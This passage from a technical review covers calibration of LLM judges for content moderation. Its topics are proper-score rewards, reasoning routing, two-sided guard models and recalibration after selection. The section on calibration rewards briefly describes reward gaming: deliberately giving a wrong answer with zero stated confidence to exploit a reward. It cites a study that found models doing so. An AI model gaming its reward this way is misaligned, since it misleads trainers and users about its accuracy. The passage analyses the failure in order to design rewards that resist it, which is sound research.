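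A perfect rule, using reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong, would have been 4 to 5 points more accurate and saved over 500 tokens per question. So the direct answer's confidence is a useful but weak guide to when reasoning is needed. These tests measured accuracy and token use, so they don't show whether the confidence in the final answers was calibrated.

A doubtful direct verdict also doesn't mean that reasoning will help. If $S$ scores the quality of a probability, the judge should reason about a case $x$ only when

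$$\mathbb{E}[S(p_1) \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[S(p_0) \mid x] > \text{cost of the trace}.$$

*StartLux-Decision* derives this condition but uses the simpler 0.9 threshold. In the data-export case, doubt came from an overlooked exception, which reasoning could find. In the ginger tea case, doubt comes from a vague rule, so reasoning may only push the probability towards one reading. A threshold on $p_0$ treats both cases alike, but a router trained on labelled cases, like that of Zhang and colleagues, could learn to distinguish them.

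### Rewarding honest probabilities

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, explain why this can push a model towards certainty. Suppose that, given everything the model can tell, "violates" has a 70% chance of being right. If the model picks "violates" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

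$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A negative Brier score instead gives

$$-0.7(1-p)^2 - 0.3p^2 = -(p-0.7)^2 - 0.21,$$

which is highest at $p = 0.7$. A scoring rule with this property, that the honest probability earns the most, is called proper.

The AutoThink models had a reward of this kind for each trace $\tau$:

$$r = S(p_1, t) - S(p_0, t) - \lambda \max(0, |\tau| - B),$$

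where $t$ is the correct answer and $S$ is a proper score that puts extra weight on errors at high confidence. The last term subtracts $\lambda = 0.0001$ for every token beyond a budget $B$ of 3,072. The reward therefore measures how far the trace improved the probabilities, less a charge for length. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies $p_0$ and $p_1$. The training compares several traces on the same question, and $S(p_0, t)$ is normally the same for all of them, so in practice the reward favours traces that lead to a good $p_1$.

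The length penalty caused most of the visible change from training. Before training, the 9B model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Training raised the share of traces that finished from 45.9% to 93.9% and cut their average length from 2,494 to 868 tokens. In separate tests on an earlier model, traces almost always finished even when the developers replaced the score with random noise, as long as they kept the length penalty.

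Calibration gains depended on using a proper score as the reward, which did better than rewarding accuracy alone. But the gains were small in the final models. Training reduced the 4B model's calibration error after reasoning from 9.0 to 8.1 points, but after temperature scaling the error was about the same with or without training. The larger models showed no clear change. The developers built on a method that TypeSafe used to train Jev, but TypeSafe has not published the reward it used, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the field.

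Calibration rewards have had larger effects on stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason, answer, and then state its confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$r = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A model could try to game such a reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which avoids any calibration penalty. Here that earns nothing. An answer with a chance $a$ of being right, reported honestly, earns on average

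$$a - a(1-a) = a^2,$$

so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an honest 50% answer would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, and a deliberate mistake at zero confidence would earn more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models gaming some reward schemes of this general kind on practical datasets.

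Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They also varied whether the model analysed its uncertainty before stating its confidence.

| Reward and prompt | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other sets, accuracy | Six other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
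| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The reward accounted for most of the improvement, and the written analysis added a little more. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC on HotpotQA rising from 0.50 to 0.69. But the calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21, so a judge trained this way on one policy could still be badly overconfident on another. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), trains on confidence stated about both the reasoning and the answer.

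Gao and colleagues instead trained the answer's own probability, the measure that reasoning damages most. They generate four traces for each question and apply a proper score to the probabilities after each trace separately. Suppose the true chance that the ginger tea listing violates the rules is 70%, and that seven of ten traces give "violates" a probability of 1 while three give it 0. The average of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but a platform that runs the judge only once gets a single trace's answer, with an expected score of 0.42. Scoring each trace separately rewards the judge for reporting 0.7 every time.

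In four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, the method improved the Brier score and the ranking of errors on MMLU-Pro, compared with a correctness reward followed by temperature scaling. With the best possible threshold, a platform could accept 12 to 38 percentage points more answers at an error rate of 20%. The traces were short, at most 256 tokens.

Gao and colleagues also had models decide whether a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem was correct, a task closer to judging. In these tests, better ranking could come with lower accuracy over all cases. That trade-off might suit a platform with enough moderators to review the doubtful cases, but not one that acts on every verdict.

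An easier remedy is to ask for the probability before the verdict. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), a study of models that predict customers' behaviour, this order cut the Brier score from 0.469 to 0.149 without any later correction. The model may give a more moderate probability because it has not yet given a verdict.

### Arguing both sides before the verdict

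A judge could also argue for each verdict before committing to one. Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence got worse when they removed the alternatives from a reasoning trace, so arguing both sides might improve calibration. Tests of this idea have mostly measured accuracy rather than calibration.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama guard to write the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, then a comparison of the two. When the training traces were being prepared, the model wrote each reading without seeing the other. In the ginger tea example, one reading would argue that the seller is only telling a family story, and the other that the seller is using the story to sell a remedy.

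The researchers also changed the training loss. Standard training gives every token equal weight, so a long trace can outweigh the single word that states the verdict. Their version averages the loss separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts. The table gives averages over three guards, each trained on a different dataset and tested on all three datasets.

| Guard | F1 on the training dataset's own test set | F1 on the other two datasets |
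|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, standard loss | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary reasoning, standard loss | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Two-sided reasoning, standard loss | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Ordinary reasoning, weighted loss | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Two-sided reasoning, weighted loss | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With the weighted loss, two-sided reasoning beat ordinary reasoning by 1.7 points on unfamiliar data but was slightly worse on familiar data. The loss made a bigger difference than the form of reasoning. The comparison doesn't include a direct guard with the weighted loss, so the results don't show how much either kind of reasoning added.

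The guard may not need to write the arguments out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) replaces the text with 32 learned tokens that the model processes in one pass. This guard was 19.4 times as fast as the original when handling one prompt at a time, and its F1 was higher in six of nine comparisons. As in Sreedhar and colleagues' study, much of the benefit seems to come from training on the reasoning.

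A judge that argues both sides still names a winner before it gives the verdict, so the verdict's probability would probably be extreme, as it was in Xu's fact-checking study. One option would be to read the probability after the two arguments but before the judge compares them.

Another approach is to take the final decision away from the model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses a formal rule to compute the verdict from the strengths of the arguments for and against. On six sets of disputes, including Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia deletion debates, the most detailed version was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a decision model with no arguments and 73.9% for a model that read the same arguments and gave its own verdict. The arguments therefore improved accuracy only when the formal rule produced the verdict.

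Seeing arguments for both sides can at least protect a judge from a misleading adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged claims about COVID-19 and climate. Their accuracy fell sharply when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, but was steadier when two debaters took opposite sides.

### Recalibrating after routing or selection

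A calibrated probability can become miscalibrated once a system uses it to choose, for example, which cases get reasoning or which of several outputs the platform keeps. We call the rule for making this choice a routing rule, to distinguish it from the written policy that the judge applies.

In *StartLux-Decision*, the 9B model checked answers to problems. Among single answers that it rated 80% to 90% likely to be right, 92% were right. The developers then had it score 32 answers to each problem and keep the one with the highest score. Among the answers it kept and rated 80% to 90% likely to be right, only 78% were right.

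Part of the reason is that the highest of 32 scores is likely to be too high by chance. A top score of 85% also suggests a hard problem, because on an easy one some of the 32 answers would normally score above 90%.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers can make its score overconfident, even if scores were roughly calibrated before selection. Suppose that answers scored at 85% are right 98% of the time on easy problems and 75% of the time on hard ones, and that half of them come from each kind of problem. Overall, 86.5% of them are right. Now suppose that an 85% answer is selected only if seven other answers to the same problem all score lower, and that each does so independently with probability 0.6 on an easy problem and 0.95 on a hard one. The 85% answer is then selected with probability $0.6^7 \approx 0.03$ on easy problems and $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$ on hard ones. Nearly all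 the selected 85% answers therefore come from hard problems, and only about 76% of them are right.

A marketplace would have this problem if its listing tool drafted 32 versions of the ginger tea advert and published the one the judge rated most likely to comply. The judge's confidence in that version would be too high even if the judge were well calibrated on ordinary listings.

Sending only doubtful cases for reasoning has a similar effect. For 11 of 12 models, when the direct verdict was doubtful, the verdict after reasoning was less accurate than other post-reasoning verdicts with the same confidence, so the early doubt was still informative. On tasks that need calculation, the effect can reverse, because those doubtful cases are the ones that reasoning fixes.

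The remedy is to fit the correction on verdicts produced after the routing rule has been applied, and to include the information the rule used. For a judge that reasons when unsure, the developers grouped labelled cases by direct confidence and fitted a separate correction in each group. Before correction, mean confidence ranged from 11.7 points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it across 184 combinations of models and routing rules. Afterwards, the gap was at most 2.7 points in either direction. On datasets not used to fit the correction, overconfidence still reached 6.1 points.

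Acceptance thresholds need the same treatment. If a share $w$ of accepted verdicts are reasoned, the overall error rate is

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{direct}} + w\,e_{\text{reasoned}}.$$

If 90% of verdicts are direct with a 3% error rate and 10% are reasoned with a 23% error rate, the overall error rate is 5%, which hides how often the reasoned verdicts are wrong. Something similar happened with the 4B model on a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, where a threshold meant to hold errors to 5% accepted reasoned verdicts that were wrong about 28% of the time. When the developers set separate thresholds for direct and reasoned verdicts, no reasoned verdict qualified.

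A correction can also fail when the mix of cases changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge that gives direct verdicts to reward a small model for correct mathematics. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Its calibration error during training was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for ordinary token probabilities from the same base model. They then trained the small model only on problems it usually failed. The judge's average estimate that an answer to these problems was correct was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were. A marketplace that sends its judge only contested listings could see a similar shift.

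*TypedBench* (2026) found that rewording a rule changed the strongest decision model's accuracy by 24 points. The same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so a single correction for the whole model would make one of them worse. The marketplace would need labelled cases for each rule, and new ones whenever it rewrote the ban on medical claims.
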